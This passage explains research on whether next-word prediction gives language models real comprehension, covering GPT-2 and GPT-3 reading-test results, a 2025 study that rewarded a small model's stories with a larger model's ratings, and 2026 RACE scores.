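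This is good evidence that a near-human cloze score did not come with near-human comprehension in 2019 or 2020. It is weaker evidence about what the models had understood, since a model that has the relevant skill can still fail on a format it wasn't trained on. Brown and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 had trouble with reading tests partly because it reads only from left to right, and some questions require going back to the passage.

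In *Once Upon a Time*, Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues (2025) argue that predicting the next word is "too fine-grained" a task to teach a model much about a story as a whole. They trained a model of the same design as the smallest GPT-2 on the BabyLM text, then had it write short stories. A larger model marked the stories for readability, coherence and creativity, and the marks served as a reward. After a million words of this further training, a model with 90 million words of ordinary training wrote stories that got higher marks than those of a model with 500 million words of ordinary training. The most heavily trained model also got better at keeping track of objects as a text moved them around, from 30.3% to 33.1%, while its score on a grammar test stayed at 77.5%.

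So a model's skill with sentences can change separately from its skill with stories, at least at this size. The experiment doesn't show that word prediction fails to teach skill with stories, since models trained to predict only 20 million words gained almost nothing from the feedback. Another language model gave the marks, and even the best story from the model with the most training is hard to follow.

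Today's leading models do well in the formats on which GPT-2 and GPT-3 did poorly. The best model in Eltahir's 2026 study scored 96.3% on RACE when given the passage. Mayer Martins and colleagues note that developers of current models follow word-prediction training with training on labelled examples and human preferences, so this improvement shouldn't be attributed to word prediction alone.
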